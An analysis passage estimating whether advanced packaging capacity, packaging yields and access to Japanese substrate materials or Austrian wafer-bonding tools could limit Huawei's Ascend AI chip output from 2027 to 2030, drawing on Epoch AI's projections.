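The number of HBM stacks largely determines how much interposer area Huawei needs. The 950DT and the 960 in the table both use about 500 mm² of interposer per stack, and the 970 uses slightly less. If Chinese HBM output grows several times over, packaging has to grow almost as much, whichever chip Huawei makes.

In 2027 there should be enough packaging for the available HBM, because CXMT is only beginning to produce HBM3E. Packaging could become the limit in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese memory will then support Ascends with nearly as much computing power as 1 million H100s. That is roughly 1 million Ascend 960s, since a 960 about equals an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. At an 80% packaging yield and 7 to 12 packages per wafer, Huawei would need 8,700 to 14,900 wafers a month.

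Chinese lines used 4,000 to 5,000 wafers a month for Ascend in 2025. If Huawei also gets half of SJ Semiconductor's 16,000-wafer expansion, it will have 12,000 to 13,000 a month. That falls within the range it would need, so packaging could plausibly be the limit. A packaging limit would be more likely if Huawei needed packages larger than three reticles and the new lines couldn't make them.

There are good reasons to doubt that packaging would become the limit. Finishing 1 million 960s would also take about 5 million compute dies. At the yields assumed earlier, that is about 8,200 SMIC wafers a month, while JP Morgan's forecast for 2026 implies only about 5,600, so logic dies might run out before packaging capacity does. SJ Semiconductor and JCET also plan to open new plants from 2028. Epoch AI itself assumes that HBM remains the limit through 2028, although it accepts that packaging or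 logic could be tighter.

Demand could be much larger by 2030. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, all as Ascend 980s, or about 3 to 4.5 million chips. If their packages were as large as the 970's in the table and seven fitted on each wafer, Huawei would need about 44,000 to 66,000 wafers a month, which is close to TSMC's total CoWoS capacity in 2025. TSMC grew to that level from about 10,000 wafers a month in three years, so China could perhaps do the same, but the plants Chinese firms have announced might not be enough.

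### What if yields fall as packages grow?

Larger packages may be the most likely way for packaging to limit Huawei. If each placement still succeeds 98% of the time, the yield would fall from 85% for the 950DT to 72% for a single-interposer 960, and each failed package would waste eight HBM stacks instead of four.

TSMC's yields show that large packages don't have to fail often, but Huawei's easiest way to limit failures is to keep the modules small. If it builds each 960 from two tested modules, about 85% of the modules should work, as with the 950DT, although joining them to the substrate would cause some further losses.

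### What if China loses access to a tool or material?

Larger packages would make Huawei more vulnerable to a ban on Japanese build-up film or glass cloth. A substrate 100 mm square has 78% more area than one 75 mm square and is harder to keep flat, so replacing the best materials with Chinese ones would be riskier. A sudden ban could make substrates the limit within months, even if Huawei had plenty of HBM. But Japan would have to agree to the ban, and Huawei could prepare by stockpiling finished substrates.

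The most sensitive tool for LogicFolding is the machine that bonds two wafers together. Epoch AI lists only one key maker, EV Group of Austria, and says US export controls don't cover the machine. The controls do cover some of the tools for through-silicon vias, which Huawei will need more of when it stacks three or more layers. Losing access to EV Group's machines could delay the folded Ascend 990 but would have little effect on 2.5D packages, which don't need them. By 2030, Chinese toolmakers will also have had several years to develop their own.
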